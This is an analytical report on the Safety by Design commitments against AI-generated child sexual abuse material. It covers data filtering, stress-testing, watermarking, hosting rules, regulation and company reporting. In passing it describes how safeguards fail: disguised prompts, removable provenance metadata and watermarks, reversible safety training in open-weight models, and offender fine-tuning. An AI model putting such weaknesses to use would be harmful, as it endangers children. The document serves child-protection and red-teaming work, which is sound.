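# The Develop, Deploy and Maintain principles of the Safety by Design commitments for generative AI

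## Where the commitments come from and how they are organized

The Safety by Design commitments for generative AI are voluntary pledges by AI companies to keep their models and services from contributing to the sexual abuse of children. Two nonprofits published them on 23 April 2024: Thorn, which builds technology for detecting child sexual abuse online, and All Tech Is Human, which works to strengthen the field of responsible technology. The pledges are grouped by three stages in the life of a generative model (one that produces text, images, audio or video), named Develop, Deploy and Maintain. Eleven companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

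Thorn's companion paper, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), explains the reasoning behind the pledges and recommends 23 measures for carrying them out. Three terms recur in it. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, and the age of a minor depends on the jurisdiction. AIG-CSAM is CSAM made with generative AI, whether the imagery is wholly synthetic or AI only added an element to existing imagery. Child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) is a broader shorthand that covers sexualizing images and audio, and also text: grooming messages, sexual extortion, advertisements and requests for CSAM, and writing that promotes sexual interest in children. A text-only model cannot generate AIG-CSAM but may well generate CSEM, so the pledges also apply to companies whose models produce only text.

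Thorn and its co-authors describe four harms. Synthetic images make it harder to identify victims because investigators looking for a child in danger have more material to sort through, some of it depicting no real child. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports in the United States, already contained over 88 million files in 2022 and over 100 million in 2023. Generative AI also creates new victims. Offenders can sexualize an ordinary photograph of a child, make new images of someone whose abuse was recorded years earlier, or produce grooming and extortion material in bulk. Some children have also used the technology against classmates. The other two harms are growing demand for abuse material and the spread of information that helps offenders commit abuse or hide it.

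The claim about demand has the weakest support. The paper cites research linking this kind of material with offending in person, but a link does not show which causes the other. Thorn (2024) words the point more cautiously on its web page about the principles, saying that easy generation lowers the social and technical barriers to sexualizing minors and may feed the mistaken belief that such images are harmless. In both places, Thorn described the prevalence of AIG-CSAM in 2024 as small but growing and argued for acting before it became large.

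### Who wrote the text and who signed it

A working group that formed in July 2023 drafted the principles. In the launch release, Thorn (2024) named nine companies that had committed to them: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon is missing from that release, although its cloud division helped write the paper. Thorn's web page, updated in July 2024, lists Amazon among the companies that committed in April and adds Invoke, a maker of image-generation software that joined in July. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company that supplies content moderation, promised only to support its clients in meeting the principles.

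The lists of authors and signatories only partly overlap. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed but are not listed as authors. Hugging Face and Inflection, an AI developer, are listed as authors but do not appear among the committed companies. Hugging Face's absence matters more because the commitments include pledges on hosting, and it runs a repository where outside developers upload models for others to download. The paper gives it as an example of an open-source provider.

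### Three layers

The commitments are organized under three principles, one for each stage of a model's life, and each principle has three sub-principles. "Develop" means the research and engineering that build a model, "Deploy" means making it available for use, and "Maintain" means keeping it safe as data and threats change.

| Stage | Sub-principle | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly and safeguard it from CSAM and CSEM | What a model learns from |
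| Develop | Use feedback loops and repeated stress-testing | Finding out what a model can be made to produce |
| Develop | Employ content provenance with adversarial misuse in mind | Showing that an image or video came from AI |
| Deploy | Safeguard products and services from abusive content and conduct | Prompts, outputs and user reports |
| Deploy | Host models responsibly | A company's own models and those of others |
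| Deploy | Encourage developers to take ownership of safety | Information published with a model |
| Maintain | Prevent services from scaling access to harmful tools | Abusive models and services on platforms and in search results |
| Maintain | Invest in research and future technology | New threats and ageing safeguards |
| Maintain | Fight CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM on platforms | Abusive content, whatever its origin |

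The level below the sub-principles consists of 23 recommended mitigations: seven for Develop, seven for Deploy and nine for Maintain. Thorn and its co-authors rate the expected impact of each as "significant" or "incremental". They also rate its scope as narrow if one organization can act alone, or wide if several may have to cooperate. The list for each stage starts with the significant, narrow measures, so that a company can begin with the most helpful steps it can take on its own. Sixteen of the 23 are rated significant, including the three rated as plainly wide in scope: building provenance into every output, assessing models before hosting them, and developing tools that protect photographs from manipulation. All these ratings are the authors' judgments and are not based on measurements.

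Each entry also names the types of organization it concerns: AI developers, AI providers, data hosting platforms, social platforms and search engines. One company may fill several of these five roles. A provider is "first-party" when it hosts only models it built itself and "third-party" when it hosts models that others built. Most entries also distinguish closed models from open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. This distinction matters because a company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect what users type and what the model returns, but it can't do so when someone else runs a downloaded copy.

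The mitigations do not map one to one onto the sub-principles, and a mitigation can be narrower than the sub-principle it implements. One sub-principle obliges every company to address the risk of having children and adult sexual content together in image, video and audio training data. The corresponding mitigation applies only to open models, apart from a line about software that makes people look younger. Some of the sub-principles are also weak. For example, companies need only consider watermarking, and only as far as it is technically feasible.

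Companies also differ in how much of the structure they accepted, so two signatories may have made quite different promises under the same name. *Safety by Design*, the first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), distinguishes committing to the principles alone from committing to both the principles and the mitigations. Stability AI lists 20 of the 23 mitigations on its own page. Meta qualified its adoption with the phrase "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves Meta to decide when a measure is appropriate.

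### The Australian framework behind the name

The phrase "Safety by Design" predates Thorn's project. Thorn's paper cites the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, as its source for the idea and acknowledges the Commissioner as a reviewer. eSafety began consulting companies, charities, parents and young people on its framework in 2018, well before image generators reached the public. In 2023 it published a position statement on generative AI, which the paper cites alongside the framework.

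eSafety's *Safety by Design* rests on three principles, with 18 practical steps under them. "Service provider responsibility" means that the burden of safety should never fall on the user alone. Its steps include making named people accountable for safety, assessing risks in writing and setting up ways to detect and remove illegal content. Under "user empowerment and autonomy", services give people tools to manage their own safety, set the safest options by default, tell users what became of their reports and let them appeal. "Transparency and accountability" includes a yearly published assessment of reported abuse, with figures on how well moderation works.

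Thorn's text keeps eSafety's central idea of preventing harm rather than repairing it afterward, along with some of the wording. For example, the mitigation on telling users what a platform forbids repeats eSafety's wording that such rules should be "accessible, easy to find, regularly updated and easy to understand". The additions are more substantial. eSafety's steps apply to online services in general and cover every kind of online harm, while Thorn's text addresses one harm and includes details that a general framework doesn't need, such as the contents of a training dataset or the files of a downloadable model. It also divides the work among developers, hosts, platforms and search engines.

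The commitments also leave out some protections for users. The nine sub-principles mention users mainly as people who can report abuse. Safe default settings are not among the 23 mitigations, and appeals come up only in advice on handling false alarms from automated detection. These gaps matter more for chatbots that children use themselves than for image generators, because the child in a manipulated photograph has often never used the service that made it, and no account setting there would have helped.

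The provisions on publication are also weaker, at least on paper. eSafety includes publishing yearly abuse figures among its basic steps, while Thorn and its co-authors list transparency reports under "further opportunities", a category for measures they considered immature or out of reach for smaller organizations. The signatories did separately agree to publish their progress. Thorn goes further than its model on third-party audits, which are also listed under "further opportunities" but are not among eSafety's 18 steps.

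### From guidance to binding rules in Australia

eSafety's framework is guidance, as voluntary as Thorn's. Since then Australia has added rules with penalties. Among them is an industry standard for "designated internet services", a legal category that covers most websites and apps other than social media and messaging. The industry had proposed a code of its own, eSafety rejected it, and the regulator wrote a standard instead. According to eSafety's *Fact sheet* (2024), the standard took effect on 22 December 2024. It covers the most harmful classes of material, including child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material.

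Two of its categories concern AI directly. A "high impact generative AI" service lets users generate material without sufficient controls against explicit sexual content or content that Australia refuses to classify. Such a service must prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation material, test its models regularly, make its outputs distinguishable as AI-made, and detect CSAM in training data, prompts and outputs. It must also show warnings to Australians who seek such material. Nearly all of these requirements have counterparts among Thorn's mitigations. The other category, "model distribution platforms", covers services where users upload models for others. These platforms must forbid abusive uses, require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models will produce such material, offer reporting tools and act against those who break the rules. Thorn also recommends that platforms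 assess each model before hosting it where feasible, but eSafety's summary of their main duties does not include this.

The definitions limit which services these duties cover. eSafety explained in a companion *Fact sheet* (2024) that a service whose controls make high-impact output unlikely falls outside the high-impact category, and that a platform hosting only its own models is not a model distribution platform. Services that supply trained models to business customers sit in the lowest risk tier. A company can therefore avoid the heaviest duties by building in safeguards, an incentive the voluntary text lacks, but this means the strictest rules fall on the services least inclined to follow them.

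A later instrument, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), extends to other restricted content, such as pornography and self-harm material. It too has categories for high-impact generative AI and model distribution platforms.

eSafety has used both. In September 2025 it gave a *Formal Warning* (2025) under the standard to a British company whose services made fake nude images from uploaded photographs. Australians were visiting those services about 100,000 times a month, and eSafety said people had used them to create exploitation material of Australian school pupils. By 27 November, as Cyber Daily's *UK-based 'nudify' app maker blocks Australian access* (2025) records, the company had cut off Australian users. A new owner later relaunched the services, eSafety reported when it ordered another major provider of the same kind to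 comply within 14 days. That provider had ignored earlier contact and faced civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, along with notices requiring search engines to delist it. In June 2026 the regulator directed a high-impact generative AI service to follow the newer code by 16 July, in eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026).

Regulatory pressure can reach companies that never signed Thorn's text. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* notes that Hugging Face changed its terms to limit misuse of the models it hosts, after warnings about harmful content involving young Australians. However, warnings and directions are eSafety's milder powers, and a service that leaves one country can keep operating elsewhere.

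### How the companies report, and who checks

Thorn has no comparable powers. It relies on publicity, and each signatory agreed to publish updates on its progress. The early reports were quarterly and came from the small companies, with Civitai and Metaphysic starting in July 2024 and Invoke in October. Thorn (2025) recorded that neither Civitai nor Metaphysic had made further progress between July and October 2024, in Metaphysic's case because it was busy raising money. Civitai's unfinished work in July 2024 included assessing models before hosting them, which was still unfinished in January 2025.

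Thorn then moved to annual reporting for, in its words, "all companies who choose to participate". The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025 and is the first to include the large companies. Portnoff and Simpson let companies either answer a survey about their actions and the measured effects, sometimes with a follow-up interview, or supply a link to a transparency report they had already published. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied links, and Anthropic and Google also answered the survey. The company-by-company findings for the Develop stage therefore have no entries for Amazon, Microsoft or Stability AI, and readers have to find the answers in the linked reports, which have no common structure.

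Survey answers vary just as much. On training data, Metaphysic described four procedures and gave figures. OpenAI wrote one sentence, saying that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its processing of personal data.

Portnoff and Simpson list what a company has "not yet implemented" only where that company agreed to the analysis, either for all of the sub-principles or for some. The Develop chapter includes these lists for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. The published shortcomings are therefore those of smaller firms that volunteered for the analysis, and the lack of a list for a large firm is not evidence that it has kept its commitments. A finding of "no gap" means only that a company's own account matches its commitment, because Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit any of the information.

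Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, cites blocked prompts, removed models and filtered datasets as proof that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. A note at the end discloses that the data are self-reported. These counts show activity, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many attempts got through.

Thorn also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells software for detecting CSAM, which 86 companies were using in the first half of 2026 according to Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026). The update does not name them. Among the signatories, Invoke has reported using Thorn's list of file fingerprints to block abusive models, though nothing indicates that it paid for the list. The 2024 paper recommends detection measures of the kind that Thorn's products carry out, and one lesson in the 2025 summary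 is that companies need tools made specifically for CSAM. That advice may be right, because a general nudity filter can miss a sexualized picture of a clothed child. The paper also lists Thorn's software among a dozen possible sources of detection tools and services, including several competitors, and disclaims any endorsement. Thorn's commercial interest is still a reason to want someone else to do the checking.

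The voluntary approach has serious arguments in its favor. Thorn presents public reports as one part of a strategy that also includes technical standards, which would allow outside audits, and advice to lawmakers on what is feasible. Demanding full audits at the start might have reduced the number of signatories. Auditing is also unusually hard in this field because a tester who produces CSAM may be committing a crime, and Meta cites US federal law as a limit on its own testing. The reports also disclose failings at Civitai and Metaphysic that no law at the time required the companies to make public.

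Outside researchers can check voluntary commitments without access to company systems, as they did with those AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned those commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to the public disclosures of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only just over half. A low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as a lack of action. But the researchers applied the same rubric to every company, including any that might have declined a gap analysis, whereas Thorn's annual report has no such common measure.

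The arrangement changed little in 2026. In August, Thorn's page still listed the same eleven companies, and its collection of progress reports linked to only one annual edition, although the second reporting year had ended in April. Thorn's mid-year update, also published in August, mentions neither a new signatory nor a second annual report.

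## Develop: training data, stress-testing and provenance

The Develop stage is the last point at which a company fully controls an open-weight model, because people who download a copy can remove any filters around it.

### Sourcing and filtering training data

Image generators learn from very large collections of pictures, often gathered from the web by software, and abusive images can get in unnoticed. Thorn gives two main reasons for keeping them out. A model trained on CSAM can produce more of it, sometimes in response to an innocent prompt, and may also reproduce a specific training image. Thorn's paper refers developers to *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), a Stanford report that David Thiel published four months before the commitments. Google told Portnoff and Simpson that in 2025 it found instances of CSAM while preparing training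 datasets and reported them to NCMEC.

The recommended first step is for developers to know where their data come from and leave out sites that experts have linked to CSAM. Thorn points them to blocking lists from Interpol and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks such material online.

Developers then have to search what remains. Hash matching finds copies of images already catalogued, but it cannot recognize new ones. British border scans have the same limit because they compare travelers' devices with a police database of millions of known abuse files, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Classifiers can fill this gap by estimating whether an unfamiliar image is abusive, though they miss some abusive images and flag some harmless ones.

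The developer should remove whatever it finds before training begins, notify the curators if the dataset came from outside, and report the material to the authorities "where applicable". That qualification reflects US law, which requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to report and preserve CSAM. A developer that only trains models may not be either kind of provider. Thorn asks companies to run the same search "where possible" on data they have already taken in. The Develop mitigations do not include retraining a model solely because it was trained on contaminated data.

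Thorn also asks developers to document these procedures and train their staff in them. According to Thorn's summary of the first year, the European Union's code of practice for AI now requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data.

### What a classifier's errors mean at scale

A classifier's recall is the share of all abusive images that it finds, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A classifier can have high recall and very low precision. In an invented example, a dataset holds 100 million images, of which 1,000 are abusive. The classifier has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless images. It therefore finds 900 abusive images but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so less than 1 percent of its flags are correct.

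| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless images (99,999,000) | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |

Only 900 of the 100,899 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9 percent. Harmless images outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If that rate were ten times lower, more than nine in ten flags would still be wrong.

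At ten seconds per flag, a reviewer would need about 280 hours to check them all and would see 111 harmless images for every abusive one. Thorn warns that the work can also cause long-term trauma. A developer could instead delete every flagged image unseen and lose only 0.1 percent of the dataset. But then nobody would have confirmed the 900 abusive images, and the commitment to report covers only "confirmed" CSAM. If one of those images showed a child the police had not yet identified, investigators might never receive it.

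The 100 missed images stay in the dataset either way. They may not be a random sample, since Thorn warns that a detector may find abuse of light-skinned children more reliably than abuse of dark-skinned children. An average recall of 90 percent doesn't show such a difference, so the developer can detect it only by measuring recall for each group separately.

### How company practice differs

Mistral AI first uses classifiers to remove all images containing nudity, and it does not analyze what those images show, to limit its staff's exposure. The company reported auditing 100 percent of its datasets but chose not to disclose how well its classifiers perform. Portnoff and Simpson note that the 100 percent refers to filtering for adult content in general. CSAM can have features that other nude images lack, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where it was made, so a filter built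 around commercial pornography may miss it.

About a year after signing, Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data and had begun applying a general adult-content filter to images collected from the web. Its risk was smaller because none of the models it trained or released in that period could produce images, video or audio.

Google uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers, and it filters at several stages of data preparation. It says many of its datasets come from services with their own protections, such as Google Search, which removed over a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. That figure does not measure how much material Search missed.

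Meta filters all the data used in its research except datasets that people have reviewed in full and data from platforms that it believes use industry-standard measures against CSAM. When judging a platform, Meta considers whether its terms forbid CSAM and whether the platform publicly states that it looks for and removes such material. The exception for platforms is hard to justify, because a public statement is easy to make and even a platform that moderates conscientiously will miss some images that hash matching or a classifier might have caught.

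Small datasets allow stricter methods. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, takes its data directly from the studios and has people review every item. It reported finding no CSAM. Reviewing 100 million images this way, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 140 years of full-time work.

### Why removal is not enough

A model can generate CSAM even if its training data contained none, because some models can combine attributes they learned separately (compositional generalization). A model trained on family photographs of children and on adult pornography, for example, may be able to combine the two. The first sub-principle therefore also commits companies to address the risk of having both kinds of content in the training data of image, video and audio generators.

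The evidence was limited when Thorn and its co-authors wrote this, and they describe when and how models combine concepts as an open research question. They cite two papers from 2023, both based on artificial tasks. The title of one, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* by Okawa and colleagues, suggests why separation might work. If a model's ability to combine two concepts depends on the product of its abilities with each, then weakening either should weaken the combination. Artificial tasks cannot establish how large that effect would be in a commercial model trained on real photographs.

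The corresponding mitigation is for developers to make their best efforts to keep images, videos and recordings of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It applies mainly to open models. A likely reason is that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can weaken a model's legitimate abilities, as Thorn acknowledges, and a company that runs a closed model can check prompts and outputs instead. Developers of closed models have therefore promised to address the risk but have no recommended change to make to their training data.

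Separation also requires judging whether each image is sexual and whether it shows a child, and the second judgment is harder. Metaphysic was the only company in the survey to describe separating images of children from sexual content. It put the accuracy of its sexual-content detector at around 95 percent and said its age-estimation tools generally performed worse. Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare material, because in the example above a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.999 percent accurate.

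Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also teach it the missing concept. The UK Government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child. Thorn claims only that separation makes this harder, which is plausible because the offender has to supply more of the data and effort. Thorn's 2025 summary asks more companies to address the combination problem for every type of model, whereas the original commitment on combined content leaves out text.

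### Stress-testing during development

The second sub-principle, stress-testing, addresses problems that remain after training data is filtered. Testers try to make an unfinished model produce abusive content, developers change the model, and the testers try again. Thorn wants this to happen throughout development, and again whenever an update makes the model more capable in a risky area. It considers a change successful if the new version is less able to produce the content when given the same query. This is a sensible minimum, but a model may learn to refuse one wording and still comply with another, so testers need new prompts as well as the old ones.

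Google gave the most detailed figures. It wrote over 19,000 adversarial prompts for child-safety testing, drawing on intelligence reports, subject-matter expertise and synthetically generated prompts. Some test whether a text model will help with grooming, and others whether an image model will sexualize its subjects. Through this work, Google evaluated over 700,000 model responses in 2024. It did not say what share of those responses broke its rules or whether that share fell from one model version to the next, so the figures don't show whether the testing made its models safer.

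Anthropic reported that its child-safety experts led testing of all its models and that outside specialists ran further tests. The results go to the teams responsible for fine-tuning and safeguards, and in some cases Anthropic updated its classifiers or usage policy in response. Mistral AI used automated evaluations and named further stress-testing as a priority for 2025.

Metaphysic was not yet stress-testing its models consistently. It had run two trials and planned to start regular tests in early 2025. It said it had put data curation first, which was understandable because its data were unusually well controlled. However, clean data cannot rule out the combination problem, and only testing the finished model can show whether it has occurred.

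### The law on testing

The most direct test would be to ask a model for CSAM and see whether it complies, but the US federal law that Meta cites as a limit on its testing restricts this. Meta says the law also forbids attempts, so a tester could be at risk even when the model refuses. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers in Britain risked committing an offense if they inadvertently produced criminal imagery.

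Companies therefore need indirect tests. Thorn suggests testing separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including content showing a specific person, and whether it can produce realistic depictions of children. A model that does both well and is good at combining concepts can probably produce AIG-CSAM. Meta tests for violations it calls "CSAM-adjacent". These methods can indicate that a model is dangerous, but they are less useful for checking a safeguard. A model may have both abilities and still refuse to combine them, and testing the abilities separately cannot show how reliably it refuses.

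Another possibility is to have a classifier score the output without displaying it, which would protect staff from seeing the images. This would not remove the legal problem where creating the material is an offense, because the model would already have created it.

Britain has begun to change its law to allow such testing. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (2025) described companies as "legally blocked" from it or facing significant legal risk, so developers could not verify whether their safeguards worked. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows ministers to create legal defenses for testers they authorize. It covers tests of whether a tool can produce prohibited material and investigations of tools that someone may have built for that purpose. The defenses can extend to making and possessing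 indecent images of children, and to a new offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, of possessing an AI model optimized to create CSAM.

An earlier version of the bill allowed authorized testing only for CSAM. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that the government had widened the testing to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and other material, such as advice on grooming techniques. The change matters for text models, which cannot produce CSAM as the commitments define it.

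Section 111 can protect testers only after ministers draft regulations and Parliament approves them. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, impose fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament will not vote on individual testers. According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to choose AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers.

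The Act permits testing but does not require it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but said testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The defense applies only to offenses under UK law, so it would not protect a company from prosecution in the United States for tests it runs there. In its 2025 summary, Thorn called for partnerships between companies and public bodies to make such testing lawful and safe.

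### Provenance: metadata and watermarks

The third sub-principle is meant to help investigators after an image has spread. If police can quickly tell that an image came from an AI model, they can concentrate on finding children in immediate danger. According to the UK Government's factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, about 265 times as many as in the previous year. But provenance alone cannot show whether a real child is involved, because offenders also use AI to make new images of real victims.

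Companies mainly mark their output with metadata or watermarks. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the image. The best-known standard, C2PA, can record the prompt, the type of media and any pictures the user supplied. A watermark is a signal in the image itself, usually invisible, that typically shows only whether a particular tool made the image. Metadata therefore gives investigators more information, but it is much easier to remove. Taking a screenshot is enough, because it copies the picture without the rest of the file.

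An offender has good reason to remove provenance metadata. Civitai's metadata, for example, can be used to trace an image to the account that created it. Missing metadata doesn't show whether an image is AI-made, because ordinary photographs may have none either. False labels would be worse, because if an offender could mark a real photograph as AI-made, investigators might give a real victim lower priority.

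Watermarks survive more handling, but a determined person may still damage or remove them. Their designers must also balance robustness against image quality and the amount of computation needed. Thorn recommends using both methods and giving hotlines and police any tool they need to read the marks. For open models, it suggests building the watermark into the generation process, either by marking the training images or by adjusting the part of the model that produces the final picture. A watermark added afterward by separate software is of little use in an open model, because users can delete that step.

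Companies commit to address adversarial misuse, but the hedges noted earlier ("considering" watermarks, and only "as technically feasible") weaken the promise. Each company decides what is feasible, and one that considers watermarking and rejects it has arguably kept this part of its promise. Some caution was reasonable in 2024, when no method was tamper-proof and a strict duty to watermark might have required technology that soon became outdated. The matching mitigation is firmer, with provenance included in every image or video by default. Neither the commitment nor the mitigation covers AI-generated audio.

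Portnoff and Simpson read the commitment strictly. They recorded that Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, the four companies whose provenance gaps they published, had not assessed and improved their methods with hostile users in mind. Civitai and Invoke had reported adding metadata to every image, and Metaphysic had reported building provenance into every model. Mistral AI relied on the C2PA metadata of the company that supplies its image generator. Invoke argued that the average user would find its metadata relatively difficult to remove, but the commitment is about people who are trying to remove it.

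The larger companies reported more. Google requires its applications that generate audiovisual content to include a robust method such as its SynthID watermark. Meta used metadata together with visible and invisible watermarks on its first photorealistic image generator. The company conceded that people might still remove the invisible markers and said it was developing classifiers to recognize AI images without them. OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with internal tools for checking whether an image came from its products.

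These efforts mostly concern services that the companies run themselves. Thorn's 2025 summary describes provenance adoption across open-source releases as "nearly zero" but gives no count. According to the 2024 paper, offenders who make new images of existing victims mainly use models already widely circulated online, so provenance is rarest in the images that investigators most need to identify.

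## Deploy: safeguarding products, hosting models and informing developers

The Deploy stage begins when a company makes a model available, either by running it on its own servers or by letting people download it. Most safeguards at this stage work only when the company runs the model itself.

### How a hosted service handles a request

When a user gives an image generator a prompt and a photograph, the service can check the text first. Civitai, which runs some of the models its users upload, combines keyword detection with a classifier that also considers the user's earlier prompts, since a prompt may look harmless on its own but not as part of a series.

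Uploaded photographs need a separate check. Anthropic and Google use hash matching to find known CSAM among uploads. According to Portnoff and Simpson, OpenAI also runs Thorn's classifier to find abusive images that are not already known, and another classifier to estimate whether a picture shows a minor. OpenAI restricts editing if the second classifier indicates a minor. This restriction matters because an offender may upload an ordinary school photograph, which is legal, in order to sexualize it.

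If the request gets through, the service can still check the result before the user sees it. Meta does this for its hosted models. Civitai scans every output for signs of minors and for sexual content, using in-house detectors that it says are 75 to 80 percent accurate. People review the images that the detectors flag, but images the detectors miss are reviewed only if a user reports them.

Output checks are necessary even where input checks are good, because an innocent prompt can produce an abusive image and a user can disguise an abusive prompt. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe image generators as particularly vulnerable to disguised prompts. According to the first annual report, neither Invoke nor Mistral AI yet checked outputs on its hosted service, and Invoke did not check uploaded images either. Invoke said it had not found a case in which its prompt monitoring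 missed an abusive request, but it had little chance of finding one without checking outputs.

When a check finds a problem, the service blocks the request and may show a warning. Meta's warning includes contact details for hotlines. Civitai warns the user immediately and suspends accounts after repeated attempts. Thorn rates these warnings as incremental, and detection, user reporting and enforcement as significant.

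A person should then review the case, since automated detectors make mistakes and a report can expose someone to a criminal investigation. OpenAI has people review every flagged image and video, including hash matches, to reduce the burden on the police. The company reports confirmed CSAM to NCMEC and can also restrict or close the account. Invoke and OpenAI try to recognize banned users who open new accounts. If the abuse comes through another company's product built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI bans that developer after repeated violations. Thorn also suggests acting on the model, for example by adding a filter rule that blocks variants of a prompt that has already produced abusive content.

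User reports can reveal what automated checks miss. Civitai received 13,156 reports of models that broke its child-safety rules, while Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI received none. Thorn recommends making reporting easy, but Civitai requires anyone who reports a model to show that the model made the offending content. This protects uploaders from false accusations, but a user who only suspects a model may have no lawful way to obtain the proof. Reports are also unlikely to expose people who make abusive images for themselves, because nobody else sees the output.

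### What the published counts can show

Portnoff and Simpson published the following figures for the first year:

| Company | Period | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | April 2024 to April 2025 | 338,292 violating prompts; 1,691,460 warnings; 191 AIG-CSAM outputs, all reported to NCMEC |
| Anthropic | April 2024 to April 2025 | 859 CSAM uploads, all reported to NCMEC |
| Google | 2024 | More than 600 uploads of apparent CSAM reported to NCMEC |
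| Invoke | July 2024 to April 2025 | 3,302 violating prompts, all reported to NCMEC |

None of these figures is a success rate. Civitai's published count would be the same whether its filters caught 99 percent of abusive prompts and missed about 3,400, or caught half and missed about 338,000. A company could estimate its misses by having people read a random sample of the prompts its filters let through. Civitai expected to have accuracy figures for a new version of its prompt detector in time for the next report, but Thorn's page listed no second annual report in August 2026.

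A rising count is also ambiguous. Invoke had detected 73 violating prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025, according to Thorn's earlier progress reports. Between those dates, it replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. The jump could come from a more sensitive detector, more misuse or both.

Civitai reported exactly five times as many warnings as violating prompts. The company said that it warns users before it has fully established their intent. That would explain why there were more warnings than violating prompts, but the exact ratio suggests that Civitai may have calculated one figure from the other.

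Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Civitai detected about 100 times as many violating prompts as Invoke but sent NCMEC far fewer reports of AIG-CSAM. Civitai reported only images that a reviewer had confirmed, whereas Invoke reported every violating prompt and did not check outputs. The upload figures from Google and Anthropic come from hash matching, so they leave out new material. At the time, Anthropic was still looking for suitable technology to detect new material.

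In the first half of 2026, Thorn's detection products found about 1.4 million suspected CSAM files among the 1.1 trillion files they checked for all the companies that use them. These newer figures do not give results for individual signatories or separate generative AI from other services. The number of abusive files that the products missed is unknown.

Public records of incidents cannot provide the missing number either. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzes 1,331 child-related AI incidents, all from voluntary collections of press, legal and advocacy reports. There is no general mandatory channel for reporting such incidents, so the collections contain only cases that someone noticed and chose to publicize.

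### Why downloaded models escape these checks

Detection, enforcement and warnings don't work for an open-weight model that someone runs on a home computer. The prompts and images never reach the developer, so it has nothing to inspect and no account to close. Thorn therefore recommends these measures only for closed models.

A developer can include a safety filter in the download or train the model to refuse abusive requests, but Kale and colleagues note that such filters are vulnerable and that users can easily reverse the training. Mistral AI relied on user reports for its open models and had not built in any warnings or other deterrents. Invoke distributes an open-source version of its software alongside its hosted service. It has no usage data from the open-source version, so its 3,302 detected prompts all come from the hosted service.

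Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, warns in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly open-weight models that they run locally. Thorn still wants companies to clean the training data of open models, test them for misuse and provide a way to report problems, as they would for closed ones. These measures make abuse harder, but developers still cannot see what users are doing.

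A hosted service's safeguards have limited effect because an offender it blocks can switch to a downloaded model. They are still useful, because many offenders evidently use hosted services anyway. Invoke said it had not expected so many attempts at misuse on a commercially hosted product. Each attempt gave the company something to report, which the same attempt on a private computer would not have done.

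### Deciding which models to host

Under the second sub-principle, companies promise more for their own models than for third-party models. They commit to assessing their own models and adding safeguards before hosting them. For third-party models, they promise to have clear rules and to host in a way that "minimizes" the number of models that generate AIG-CSAM.

Thorn recommends sorting image and video models into four categories according to their ability to produce AIG-CSAM:

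| Category | The model | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot generate AIG-CSAM | Host it |
| 2a | Can generate it when a user explicitly asks | Add safeguards before hosting, or allow hosted use only |
| 2b | Can generate it without an explicit request | Add safeguards before hosting, or allow hosted use only |
| 2c | Was optimized to generate it | Never host it |

Safeguards might involve retraining the model or editing it to weaken a particular ability. Where neither is practical, Thorn recommends hosted-only access, which lets people use the model on the host's servers but not download it. The host can then apply the same prompt and output checks as for a closed model. Hosted-only access works best for a new model, because it doesn't affect copies already in circulation.

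Category 2a may cover many general-purpose image models, since some can combine concepts they learned separately. Applying the categories strictly could therefore end unrestricted downloads of models with many legitimate uses. This would mainly hurt open-source developers and their users, since companies with closed models already offer only hosted access.

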